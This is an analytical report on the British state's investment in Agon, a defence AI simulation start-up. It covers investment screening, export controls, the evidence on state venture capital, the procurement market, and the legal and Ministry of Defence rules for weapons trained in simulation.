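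The government is changing which AI companies are covered. It consulted on new definitions from July to October 2025 and published its decisions in March 2026, in a response on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. The new AI definition will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and exclude most that only use them. Agon should remain covered because it plans to train its own models. Its testing business is harder to classify because the government said it would reconsider which kinds of testing matter for national security. The changes need secondary legislation, which was still pending in late September, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* (2026), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

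### Export licences between London and Berlin

Agon probably needs government permission to send parts of its software abroad, including to its own office in Berlin. The UK Military List covers software specially designed for military use that simulates weapon systems or military operations, which closely matches Agon's description of its product. The controls also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This can include source code, models and designs, but not publicly available information.

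If an engineer in London emails controlled code to a colleague in Berlin, or lets the colleague download it, Agon has exported it. Agon needs a licence for this even though Germany is in NATO and both engineers work for the same company. An open licence can cover repeated transfers to an approved destination, so Agon would not have to apply before every email. It has not said which licences it holds.

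How Agon divides work between its two offices could determine how many governments have a say over a product. Germany has its own controls on code written in Berlin, so if the Berlin team built the simulator's model of radar jamming, Agon might need German permission to send it to London or sell it to a third country. A similar problem affected the Typhoon fighter, which Britain builds with Germany, Italy and Spain. Germany held up a British-led sale to Saudi Arabia for years before dropping its objection in January 2024.

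American export law could also apply if the product contains controlled American components or technical data. An American shareholder alone does not bring British software under that law.

The government can use licensing to stop controlled technology from leaving the country, but not to make Agon develop a product, keep its best engineers or serve the British armed forces first.

### A hypothetical American takeover

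Suppose the state paid £10 million (about $13.1 million) for 2.9% of Agon in 2026, and a later funding round reduced its stake to 2.5%. Suppose also that in 2028 an American defence software company offers $1.5 billion for all of Agon, and the directors recommend the offer.

The state's shares would now be worth $37.5 million, almost three times what it paid. The state could refuse to sell, but venture agreements usually contain a drag-along clause, which lets a large majority of shareholders force the rest to join a sale. Even without that clause, a bidder that wins 90% of the shares it has bid for can generally force the remaining holders to sell. Unless the state had a special veto, its shares would not stop the takeover.

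The screening law could keep the technology under British control. A buyer would have to notify the government because it would go from owning none of Agon to owning all of it, and Agon works in a sensitive area. A purchase completed without approval would be void under section 13 of the Act, meaning it would have no legal effect.

Officials would have 30 working days for a first review. Ministers cleared 95.6% of the notifications reviewed in 2025–26 without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). A deal involving Agon would be much more likely than average to face closer scrutiny, because defence and dual-use companies are often among the cases that ministers call in.

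In a policy statement under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, updated in 2024, the government describes three risks that it considers before a call-in. Applied to this deal, they would look like this:

- Target risk is the danger that comes from what the company does. It would be high, because Agon's scenarios could reveal how British and allied systems fail.
- Acquirer risk depends on the buyer's behaviour, owners and links to hostile states. It would probably be low for an established American defence company.
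- Control risk rises with the amount of control the buyer gains. It would be as high as possible, because the buyer would own all of Agon.

A low acquirer risk would not guarantee approval. In one example in the statement, ministers might call in a British investor's purchase of 49% of a British AI startup, partly because the technology is sensitive and partly because a complicated fund structure hides who ultimately owns the investor. RUSI reports that buyers with American links were involved in 23% of the cases called in during 2025–26, compared with 30% for Chinese links and 52% for British ones. Some cases count in more than one group.

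After a call-in, ministers would have 30 more working days, which they could extend by 45. The whole process could take 105 working days, or about five months, and longer if officials had to wait for information. Ministers would then either clear the deal or make a final order, which can block it or impose conditions. To make an order, they must conclude that a national security risk probably exists and that the measures are necessary and proportionate.

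Ministers would be more likely to impose conditions on a sale than to ban it. Only one of the nine final orders they made in 2025–26 prohibited a deal, and the buyer in that case was Chinese-backed. In 2025, they let the American-owned company QDI buy Oxford Nanoscience but required it to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there. For Agon, they might require the buyer to keep a complete copy of the code in Britain, maintain a British engineering team, continue supplying the Ministry of Defence and restrict access to confidential scenarios.

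Such conditions are easier to enforce for a factory than for software. Inspectors can see whether a production line is running, but it is harder to tell whether a software company is still British in substance. A British office could still hold the code after the best engineers had left and the owner had moved new development to California. American export controls could then cover the new work, so Britain might keep full use of the 2028 version but need American permission to use the 2030 one.

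Ministers would also be judging a sale from which the state would profit. The Cabinet Office publishes the results of the screening system and probably also runs the Sovereign AI Fund. Under government policy, ministers may use the call-in power only to protect national security. They could not block the sale simply to keep jobs in London, or approve it because taxpayers would triple their money.

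### What was different when Google bought DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the time, ministers could intervene in a merger on national security grounds, but generally only if the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together had at least a quarter of a market. DeepMind had little revenue, and its best-known work was a program that learned to play Atari games.

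If Google bought DeepMind today, ministers could call in the purchase for review regardless of DeepMind's size. Google might not have to notify them, because general research on game-playing programs doesn't obviously fit the current list of AI work that requires notification, which covers robotics, identification and cyber security. A buyer of Agon would more clearly have to notify ministers, because Agon works openly on military machines.

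A company can pass the location test for years after Britain has lost control of its technology. DeepMind stayed in London under foreign ownership and grew into one of the world's leading AI laboratories, so Britain kept the jobs and expertise. But decisions about how to use its technology passed to its American parent, Google. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, said in 2015 that the sale terms barred military use of DeepMind's technology. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and the British government had no vote on that change.

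### "In Europe, for Europe"

The government and Agon's founders describe different kinds of sovereignty. The AI minister said that the UK needs "sovereign defence AI capabilities", while Constant said that Agon would build its systems "in Europe, for Europe". Hussain said that the company began as a project to unite European founders, investors and governments. These aims are compatible if the concern is dependence on the United States or China. They could conflict if Britain and Germany disagreed about an export, or if both wanted the same engineers during a crisis.

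Agon may also shift towards the continent as it expands. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, generally requires recipients to be based in the EU or an associated country and not controlled from elsewhere. Moving work and decision-making to Berlin might make it easier for Agon to win this funding. Britain would gain from the company's growth but could lose some control over its technology.

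There is no evidence that any of Agon's American investors, such as Lux Capital and XYZ, controls the company or can obtain its code. But venture funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, usually by selling their shares, and the highest bidder for a successful defence AI company could well be American. The state might then be the only shareholder with a reason to prefer a lower offer from a British buyer.

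The case for accepting allied money is still strong, because a British company that fails for lack of money provides no sovereign capability. The state probably supplied only a small part of the $70 million, and without the rest Agon might have stayed too small to be useful or have sold itself early. Foreign customers would make it less dependent on one ministry's budget. They could also contribute scenarios that Britain lacks, such as those with Baltic weather or a different army's drones.

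The opposing case is that Agon must consider more people's interests as it adds investors, customers and offices. A foreign customer might demand exclusive use of a feature, or first claim on support staff in an emergency. These commitments could limit Britain's access without anyone selling a share, so the screening law might never apply.

The government does not treat all investment from allied countries as safe. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal for a fast track for accredited "allied" investors. Judging each deal separately is slower, but it suits a company like Agon, because even a buyer from a friendly country may pose a risk if it gains access to confidential scenarios.

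On the public evidence, allied investment is more likely to help British capability than to harm it while Agon is small and unproven. That would change if the armed forces came to depend on the software. By then Britain would need its own working copy and the right to modify it, and both would be easier to negotiate before Agon became hard to replace.

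## Was public venture money the right tool, and is there a market?

Agon could probably have raised most of its $70 million without the state, because private investors led the round and several of them already owned shares. Finding customers looks harder, and the state's shares don't oblige anyone to buy the simulator. A purchase contract could have given the Ministry of Defence a working copy, the right to modify it and early test results. The case for buying shares instead depends on what the two funds add besides cash, and on whether enough weapon makers and governments will pay for a simulator they don't own.

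### What the state's money may have added

Additionality is the difference between what happened with public money and what would have happened without it. The British Business Bank's *Interim Evaluation of British Patient Capital* (2023), which assesses a state programme that invests in venture funds, distinguishes three cases. Additionality is full if a company would otherwise have raised nothing, and partial if it would have raised less or waited longer. If it would have raised the same amount at the same time, the public money is deadweight.

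For a single funding round, the additional capital per pound or dollar of public money is:

A = (R₁ − R₀) / S

The effect of the public investment can be measured by dividing the extra money Agon raised because the state took part by the amount the state contributed. Suppose the two funds together paid $13 million (about £10 million) of Agon's $70 million. If private investors would have bought all the shares anyway, the public money added nothing to the round. If Agon would otherwise have raised $65 million, each public dollar added 38 cents. If some private investors joined only because the state did, and Agon would otherwise have raised $50 million, each public dollar added $1.54.

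Nobody outside the deal knows R₀, but the circumstances suggest that A was low. Agon raised its Series A less than six months after its $30 million seed funding, according to Tech.eu, and existing backers were willing to invest again. If private investors wanted more shares than Agon was selling, the funds took the place of other buyers. The funds' demand may also have helped Agon negotiate a higher price, which would have benefited its founders and earlier investors.

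Only one of the funds' other possible contributions, a share of any profit, requires the state to own part of Agon. The government could introduce the company to military users, or endorse it by placing an order, without buying shares.

### The research on state venture funds

Studies of state venture capital have found fairly good results when public money joins private money, but weaker results for funds that the state itself owns. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that companies with both state and private investors raised more than companies with private investors alone. Markets with more state funding also had more venture-backed companies and more money per company, which suggests that public money mostly adds to private money. Companies with mixed funding were more likely to list on a stock market or be sold to another company,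 largely because they had raised more.

The working paper of the same title by Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010) covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Of the 1,918 with some state support, 18.93% had a successful exit, compared with 15.26% of the others. The state might have chosen companies that would have succeeded anyway, so the researchers used the general availability of state funding in each country and year to predict which companies received it. That availability has little to do with any one company's quality. The pattern remained, although the researchers warned that governments may choose to be more active in some markets than in others.

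In that paper, companies did better than privately funded ones if the state supplied less than half of their venture money, and worse if it supplied most but not all of it. The advantage appeared only when governments supported private funds, for example with tax credits or matching money. Minority investments by government-owned funds had no significant effect. The researchers counted In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, as government-owned, and the two British funds would belong in the same group when they buy shares directly through a state-owned company. The paper's main positive result is therefore weak support for the Agon deal, even though the state's stakes in Agon are small.

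An exit is also a poor measure of whether the government gets what it wants from Agon. If an American company bought Agon at a good price, the sale would count as a success in this research, even if Britain lost control of the technology.

Newer European research also supports investing through private funds. *The performance of government-backed venture capital investments* (2025) analyses more than 20,000 deals between 2000 and 2018. Companies with direct public investors performed consistently worse than those with purely private investors, while companies that received public money through other funds performed better. The public investors who used other funds had picked well-connected ones, but added no value beyond that choice.

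The government announced an arrangement closer to this model one week after the Agon deal. Military Technologies' *UK publishes defence finance strategy as private pledges reach £16 billion* (2026) describes a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and the investment firm Bridgepoint. The ministry expects the partnership to mobilise at least £500 million. It will supply a list of military problems, and Bridgepoint will decide independently which companies to back. Bridgepoint plans to invest between £10 million and £250 million in each company, so Agon could be a candidate in a later round.

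An OECD working paper, *What is the role of Government Venture Capital for innovation‑driven entrepreneurship?*, found that state-backed companies were generally riskier than privately backed ones, raised less follow-on funding and produced less innovation. When private investors also took part, however, the companies' innovation and exits were comparable to those of companies with private money alone. This suggests that co-investment avoids the usual weaknesses of state funds, but it doesn't show that the state's money improved the results. *Venture Capital and High-Tech Start-Ups in Europe*, a review of 34 studies, found that government venture capital had positive effects, but smaller ones than independent private venture capital.

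### What British evaluations found

Evaluators of British Patient Capital surveyed 48 companies that had received money from its funds and asked what would have happened without it:

- 20 companies (42%) said they would have raised the same amount at the same time from someone else.
- 23 companies (48%) said they would have raised less, waited longer, or both.
- 5 companies (10%) said they would probably or definitely have raised nothing.

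With so few answers, the true share of similar companies that would have raised the same money anyway could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The evaluators thought 42% was somewhat too high, since founders may overestimate their appeal to other investors. Fund managers expected that very few of their companies would have raised the same money anyway, but managers have an incentive to believe their own investment mattered. In their summary, the evaluators adopted the managers' view, which is hard to reconcile with the survey.

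The evaluation estimated that the programme generated £3.20 of economic value for every £1 of cost. It also found that the companies' turnover and valuations grew at the same percentage rate as those of similar companies with other equity investors. The British Business Bank evaluation found that the shortage of British venture capital was most severe at Series B and later, stages Agon has not yet reached.

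Public money can matter much more when private investors withdraw. In the British Business Bank's *Future Fund was critical for business survival finds independent assessment*, 70% of surveyed companies said they would have closed within 12 to 36 months without the Future Fund, a pandemic support scheme. Agon had far better alternatives in 2026 than those companies had in 2020.

No comparable evaluation of NSSIF appears to be public. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes ministers' written answers, gives figures for the money NSSIF invests through other funds. By June 2023, £92 million of it had reached 217 companies, and private investors had put in £718 million alongside it. That is £7.80 of private money for each public pound, but the ratio doesn't show how much of the private money would have been invested anyway. The British Business Bank has had a similar problem with its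 programmes. *Final report British Business Bank*, a review of a proposed subsidy to the bank, asked for more detail on how it tests for additionality.

### Shares compared with a purchase contract

Suppose the government has £10 million to spend on Agon. If it buys shares, Agon's directors decide how to spend the whole sum, and the government gets up to 2.9% of the company but no software. If the Ministry of Defence instead orders £10 million of simulated testing, it gets results it can use, and it can ask for a licence to modify the code or the right to publish failures. Agon gives up no shares, but if the work costs £6 million, it has only £4 million left for other development.

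A contract can also limit the state's loss. The ministry could pay in four stages of £2.5 million and test the product at each stage, for example by checking how well the simulator predicts the results of live flights. If Agon failed the first test, the ministry could keep the remaining £7.5 million. A shareholder usually can't get its money back if a product disappoints.

Buying shares makes more sense when the product barely exists. The ministry may not yet know what to order, and a detailed contract could tie Agon to requirements that turn out to be wrong. A competition for the contract would also take time. If Agon later sold its software around the world, the state would profit as a shareholder but not as a customer.

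The government can combine equity investment with contracts. NSSIF's *What we do* describes research and development contracts that connect companies with government users, alongside its equity investments. Sovereign AI also buys products. Military Technologies reported on 2 December 2026 that Sovereign AI's first procurement contracts had gone to Doubleword and to Arondite, the British maker of orchestration software. Agon has announced no such contract. A contract could have added an early test of whether the product is useful to the state's investment.

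### Why procurement can matter more than capital

Defence start-ups often complain that armed forces are willing to try new technology but slow to buy it. A trial may need only a small research budget and an interested officer, while a large order usually needs a formal requirement, a place in the ministry's spending plans and a competition. The company must pay its staff in the meantime, and venture capital helps it survive that wait without making the ministry buy any sooner.

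If Agon spent $3 million a month, for example, its $70 million would last about 23 months. If one important order were delayed by nine months, Agon would spend $27 million, more than a third of the money, while it waited. It might then have to raise more before it could show investors any sales, probably at a lower valuation.

The Defence Investment Plan, which sets out the ministry's main spending choices, was due in autumn 2025 but came out months late. techUK (2026), a trade body for technology companies, responded to its publication on 30 June 2026. Shephard Media's *As the new year starts, the UK defence spending delay continues* attributed the delay to the prime minister's concerns about affordability. Until the plan appeared, suppliers could not easily tell which programmes would receive money.

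Small contracts are easier to get but may not support a large company. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025* (2025), the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, spent £413 million with UK companies in one year on 1,128 technology projects, an average of about £366,000 per project. Agon would need about 27 contracts of that size to earn £10 million.

### The ministry's promises

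The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for the Ministry of Defence to agree contracts for fast-moving commercial technology within three months, and to spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year. The ministry's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) set out £298 billion of defence spending over four years. It includes over £5 billion for autonomous systems and £1.6 billion for UK Defence Innovation, the ministry's organisation for adopting new technology. Another £200 million is for two AI programmes, Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER.

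These sums are large compared with Agon's needs, but not all of the money represents new opportunities for start-ups. In Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment* (2026), the defence minister Luke Pollard says that the 10% will include a significant number of existing programmes, so the ministry could reach the target partly by counting work it had already planned. The £1.6 billion for UK Defence Innovation averages £400 million a year, the same figure the 2025 strategy promised it. If the earlier figure was an annual budget, the new plan continues funding at about the same rate.

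There is little evidence yet of how far the ministry has kept these promises. *£11.8bn in 10 days* (Jones, 2026) reports Wes Streeting's claim that the plan had produced £11.8 billion of contracts in ten days. That suggests the ministry can sign contracts quickly once it has a budget, but the total doesn't show how much went to new suppliers. *Industry relief over UK DIP tempered by lack of detail* (Hill, 2026) reports that industry leaders welcomed the plan but worried about its details and implementation. The ministry must publish its first progress report by July 2027. A separate target, to increase yearly spending with smaller companies by £2.5 billion, runs until May 2028.

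One reform could even make it harder for Agon to win a large order. The Ministry of Defence found that 47 of its 49 major projects were late or over budget when the government took office, and it now plans to start work on new capabilities only when its most senior official judges them affordable. This should prevent projects that the ministry can't pay for, but it may also make it harder to fund a product that wasn't in the original plan. The ministry has left some spending for 2030 to 2035 unallocated to respond to new technology, but Agon, founded in 2026, would have to wait years for that money.

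The United States has a much larger market for companies like Agon. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026) reports that the federal government committed $4.3 billion to investor-backed national security companies in fiscal year 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. That is about eight times UK Defence Innovation's average yearly budget, although the American total probably includes large production contracts.

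### Possible buyers

Agon has named no customers. The most obvious candidates are small makers of drones and interceptors, which need to test their products against jamming and mass attacks but can rarely afford to build a detailed simulator. They may not be able to pay Agon much either. Large weapon makers have more money, but they often have their own simulators and confidential flight data that they would hesitate to share. They might still pay for an outside test if governments accepted the results.

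Governments could use Agon's arena to compare competing products before buying them. If the ministry spent 1% of its £5 billion for autonomous systems on simulated testing and gave all of that work to Agon, the company would earn £50 million over four years, or £12.5 million a year. At ten times its yearly revenue, Agon would be worth £125 million (about $163 million), well below the $450 million valuation at which investors bought shares in November. That valuation therefore makes sense only if Agon finds customers abroad, sells much more than testing, or gets a far larger share of British spending.

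### Rivals

Applied Intuition, Constant's former employer, is probably Agon's closest rival. It has sold simulation software to carmakers for years and also sells to armed forces. In 2025 it bought EpiSci, one of the companies whose AI programs had flown the X-62A. Applied Intuition can therefore offer both the simulator and the model that controls the aircraft, the combination Agon now wants to build.

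Helsing already trains its own air combat AI and has little obvious need for another company's software. Lockheed Martin runs its own simulated arena and opens it to other teams through AI Fight Club. Either company could still buy independent tests from Agon, but Agon would find those tests harder to sell if it also sold models that competed with theirs.

Established suppliers of military simulation have detailed terrain, models of existing weapons and long relationships with armed forces. BAE Systems bought one of them, Bohemia Interactive Simulations, for $200 million in 2022. Bohemia's software mainly trains soldiers, so it needs to look convincing and run in real time. A simulator for reinforcement learning has to run thousands of copies much faster than real time. Agon may have an advantage if older products can't easily do this, but it hasn't published speed or accuracy figures that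 would allow a comparison.

### A shared supplier or part of a larger platform

A shared supplier could save drone makers money. If a good battlefield simulator costs £30 million to build and ten drone makers each build one, they spend £300 million on similar software. If they all use Agon's, they could split the £30 million and pay £3 million each, plus Agon's profit and the cost of connecting their own systems. Governments could also compare products more fairly if every maker ran the same scenarios.

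The video game industry partly supports this argument. Many studios rent a game engine from a company such as Unity, which Agon's chairman founded, because building their own would cost too much. Some of the largest studios keep their own engines because they can afford the engineers and want control over the features that make their games distinctive. Defence could divide in the same way, with Agon serving the smaller companies.

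The opposing argument is that a separate simulation supplier cannot last because simulation is too closely tied to the rest of an autonomous system. Developers who train a drone need its exact flight data, sensor errors and control software, all of which change often. A large company can adjust its own simulator the same day, while Agon's customers would have to share the changes with Agon and wait for an update. Large suppliers can also include simulation in the price of a drone or software package, which makes it harder for Agon to charge for it separately.

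Past acquisitions fit this second argument. Shield AI, an American maker of autonomous aircraft and software, bought Heron Systems in 2021, a year after Heron won the AlphaDogfight Trials. Larger companies also bought Bohemia and EpiSci. These cases show that defence and autonomy companies often prefer to own this kind of technology. That doesn't mean independent suppliers always fail, since a sale can be a good result for founders and investors.

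Agon has a better chance of selling tests to many companies than of selling them training. Buyers have a reason to want weapons tested by someone other than the maker, even if every large company has an excellent simulator. Agon's training business is less protected, because a company that controls both the drone and its data can more easily do the training in-house. If Agon trains its own models, it may earn more from each customer but lose the neutrality that makes its tests attractive. Repeated paid orders from companies with no links to its founders would be good evidence that the market accepts both activities.

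### How the price compares with the market

British venture funds raised only around £2 billion from their own investors in 2025, according to UK Private Capital's *Venture Capital in the UK 2026* (2026). Agon's round of about £54 million equals 2.7% of that total, although foreign funds supplied part of the round. Defence start-ups seem to have found money more easily than this weak market would suggest, judging by Greenjets' Series A and the much larger round that Cambridge Aerospace was reportedly close to completing.

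The government's figure of £16 billion in private capital for UK defence and resilience over the past year is a poor guide to investment in start-ups. According to Military Technologies, the figure includes loans and guarantees, such as a £1.8 billion package that helps Ukraine buy British-made equipment. It also includes up to £5 billion from the National Wealth Fund and the British Business Bank, both state-owned.

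Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the weeks before the Agon announcement. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and stood about 12% below its October record. On the day of Wraight's report on Agon, Financial News showed the S&P 500, a broader American index, down another 2.7%. Agon's investors may have agreed their price before the fall. A private company's valuation usually stays the same until it sells more shares, so the $450 million valuation could be out of date. If investors now valued Agon 25% lower, a stake bought for £10 million would be worth £7.5 million.

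### What a later sale would return

If the Sovereign AI Fund paid £10 million and the $450 million valuation is post-money, the stake's value in a sale is:

value = £10 million × sale price ÷ $450 million

| Sale price | Value of the stake | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $200m | £4.4m | £5.6m loss |
| $450m | £10.0m | None |
| $2bn | £44.4m | £34.4m profit |

The calculation leaves out dilution and preference rights and assumes a constant exchange rate. If the valuation is pre-money, the stake would be worth £3.8 million in the $200 million sale and £38.5 million in the $2 billion sale.

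Dilution would reduce the profit. If Agon sold 15% of the company in each of two more funding rounds and the fund didn't take part, the fund's stake would bring £32 million in the $2 billion sale. Preference rights could reduce any loss. If all investors held standard preferred shares and Agon raised nothing more, a $200 million sale would cover the $100 million they had put in, and the fund would get its £10 million back.

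If these two sale prices were the only possible outcomes, again without dilution or preference rights, the $2 billion sale would need a probability of about 14% for the fund to break even on average. A higher standard is the five-year adjusted return of 3.9% in the British Business Bank's figures for 2025–26. At 3.9% a year, £10 million grows to £12.1 million in five years, and the $2 billion sale would need a probability of about 19% to match that.

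Venture funds as a group rarely come close to multiplying their money by 4.4. Crowdfund Insider's *UK VC Market Compares Favorably to EU, US* (2025) reports that UK funds launched between 2020 and 2023 were worth £1.22 for every £1 investors had paid in, compared with $1.14 per dollar in the United States. Much of that value is still an estimate, because young funds have sold few of their companies.

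Even the £34.4 million profit would pay for only about one month of UK Defence Innovation's work. For the defence budget, it matters far more whether Agon's tests help the ministry avoid buying drones that don't work.

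## What rules apply to weapons trained this way?

Britain has no law specifically for AI weapons. Its armed forces must follow the law of armed conflict whatever weapon they use, and the Ministry of Defence has its own rules for dependable AI. Most of these duties fall on the state, so Agon can train a weapon's software before anyone has checked whether the armed forces could lawfully use that weapon.

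The Cabinet Office described Agon's work in milder terms than the company had at its launch, when it advertised an arena where weapons "learn to fight". Narayan praised "defence AI that's been built in the right way", but in the same announcement Constant spoke of machines that will make decisions "at a speed and scale that humans alone cannot match".

Both descriptions can fit the same product. Tech.eu's example, counter-drone weapons that practise shooting down swarms, is both defence against drones and a weapon learning to fight. The legal risk depends more on what the weapon attacks and where than on which description is used. An interceptor that hits a drone over the sea endangers few people, but over a city its debris could kill someone. A developer could also use similar training methods for a munition that attacks vehicles with people inside.

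### The law of armed conflict

Most rules of the law of armed conflict apply regardless of technology, as Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, explain. In December 2024, 159 countries voted for a United Nations resolution affirming that international law covers every stage in the life of a military AI system. Two voted against it and five abstained. Three rules matter most for an autonomous weapon:

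- Distinction requires the armed forces to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military targets, and to attack only the latter.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.
- Precautions are the steps that commanders must take to protect civilians, such as doing everything feasible to verify a target and giving a warning when circumstances permit.

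None of these rules contains a number that a programmer could copy into a scoring rule. Sari and Evans point out that the law doesn't define how much effect on civilians makes a warning necessary, or what makes a warning effective. Both depend on the circumstances, and countries still disagree about some of the answers. The law also forbids attacking a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting, but a camera may not be able to distinguish that soldier from one lying down to take aim.

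People who use an AI program in an attack must make sure that the attack is lawful, even if they rely on the program for factual or legal judgements. Recognising a lorry in an image is a factual judgement, and developers can measure how often a program gets it right. Whether the lorry is a lawful target is a legal judgement, because the same lorry might carry ammunition one day and food for civilians the next.

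### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For the UK, the duty applies when government bodies study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare.

Sari and Evans write that the duty may also apply when the UK funds, sponsors or otherwise supports private development, for example through a defence accelerator. It does not apply to weapons that companies develop independently. The investment in Agon falls between these cases. Public money helps pay for Agon's work, but the government doesn't appear to direct it, and a simulator isn't itself a weapon. A trained model that selects targets for a munition would be much closer to being a weapon.

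In practice, the ministry would most likely review a complete weapon, such as a drone with its trained model, when it considered buying one. By then, a company could have spent years on a system that British forces can't lawfully use, because Article 36 does not forbid anyone to develop or own a weapon that fails the review. Sari and Evans warn that the ministry would then have to pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law.

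### The ministry's rules on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It explicitly covers reinforcement learning in autonomous systems. Ministry staff must apply five principles: consider the effects on people, make humans responsible, understand the system well enough, reduce bias and harm, and show that the system is reliable.

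Several of the detailed requirements bear directly on simulated training:

- Testers must check the AI across all the conditions for which its developers designed it, including realistic extreme cases. They must also show that it behaves safely outside those conditions.
- Developers must keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for independent verification.
- If a test environment differs from the final operational system, the ministry must analyse the differences and reduce the risks they create.
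- After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, because a model can lose skills when it learns others.
- A model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as that data.

The last requirement could be a problem for Agon, because it could not freely sell other customers a model trained on secret British records. The policy also recommends care with synthetic data, which can contain misleading clues.

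Every project receives an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. Projects with the most serious risks go to one of the ministry's top officials or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that helps to destroy targets gets special attention. The rating depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, so test results can affect who makes the decision. If a simulator is unrealistically easy, a weapon could look safer than it is, and the decision could go to someone less senior.

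The ministry called the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Some of them now exist. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, newer guidance for industry calls for documents describing the risks of a whole system, not only its model's performance. But according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool created with the ministry's research laboratory, the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public. Outsiders therefore can't see exactly how officials would rate a weapon trained in Agon's arena.

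The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026. A newer edition does not appear to be public. In a June letter, UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the ministry's leaders promised to develop its legal and ethical framework for AI. They also made swarms of uncrewed systems one of four priorities for Taskforce RAID, so the ministry is expanding its use of autonomous systems while still working on the rules.

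Sari and Evans criticise the balance of the existing policy, which has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on law. Its passages on assurance don't mention legal requirements. A start-up that read the policy closely would learn that it needed legal advice, but not what evidence could show that a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough.

### Which duties reach Agon and its investors

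The Geneva Conventions bind states, not companies. The UK accepts a duty to ensure that everyone in its jurisdiction respects them, and Sari and Evans interpret this duty as covering AI developers. However, few rules in the law of armed conflict concern weapon design, so the duty has little effect until someone uses a weapon.

Agon's staff have some legal duties of their own. The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it a crime to help someone commit a grave breach, such as launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An engineer who knowingly supported such an attack could face prosecution. Ministers can also refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product for serious violations. Under international guidelines, companies should respect the law of armed conflict, but these guidelines are not binding.

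JSP 936 would affect Agon mainly through contracts. Ministry teams must require AI suppliers to demonstrate their competence. If a supplier uses third-party software, the ministry must also ask for a convincing argument that the software hasn't made the final product less trustworthy. A drone maker that trained its product in Agon's arena would therefore need evidence about the simulator before selling the drone to the ministry. This requirement would not apply if the company sold only to another country.

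The state's shares do not close this gap, because JSP 936 applies to Ministry of Defence staff and the Sovereign AI Fund is outside that ministry. The Cabinet Office wrote of using AI in defence "ethically, responsibly and rapidly", but the statements it published from the minister, the founders and the fund name no ethical or safety condition that Agon must meet. Either fund may have such conditions in its investment policy or in the unpublished contract.

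A contract could impose duties that the law does not. For example, the funds could have asked Agon to apply JSP 936 to all its military work, to report serious test failures, or to refuse customers that wanted to attack people without human approval. Agon could lose sales because of such conditions, which might reduce the value of the state's shares. The public would also learn from them what ministers mean by defence AI "built in the right way".

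### Britain's position on human control

Britain does not ban every weapon that selects its own targets. The UK Ministry of Defence requires "meaningful human control", which means people must be involved in a way that suits the context. It has no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it judges a system by how it does its task rather than by the task itself. The ministry accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out ethically, but it considers it much more likely that an acceptable design can be found.

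This policy doesn't necessarily require a person to approve every shot. An operator might approve each target, or set an area, a time limit and a type of target before launch and let the weapon act within those limits. The second arrangement could be reasonable for interceptors over empty sea during a mass drone attack, but it would be much harder to justify for a munition searching for vehicles in a town.

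American policy is similarly flexible. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both wordings let armed forces adapt to different weapons, but they also make it hard for outsiders to say that a particular weapon breaks the policy.

Sari and Evans argue that the legality of an attack depends on whether people and machines together meet the legal requirements, not on how much of the thinking the machine does. An operator who approves 50 targets in a minute without checking any provides little legal protection. By the same reasoning, an attack isn't unlawful just because nobody approved the final target. Supporters of stricter rules reply that a clear requirement for human approval would be easier to enforce than a judgement about each system.

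British governments have long argued that existing law is sufficient and have preferred shared standards of good practice to a new treaty. Britain was not among the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations before the United Nations conference in November 2026.

### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch blames this rule for most of the lack of progress and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it.

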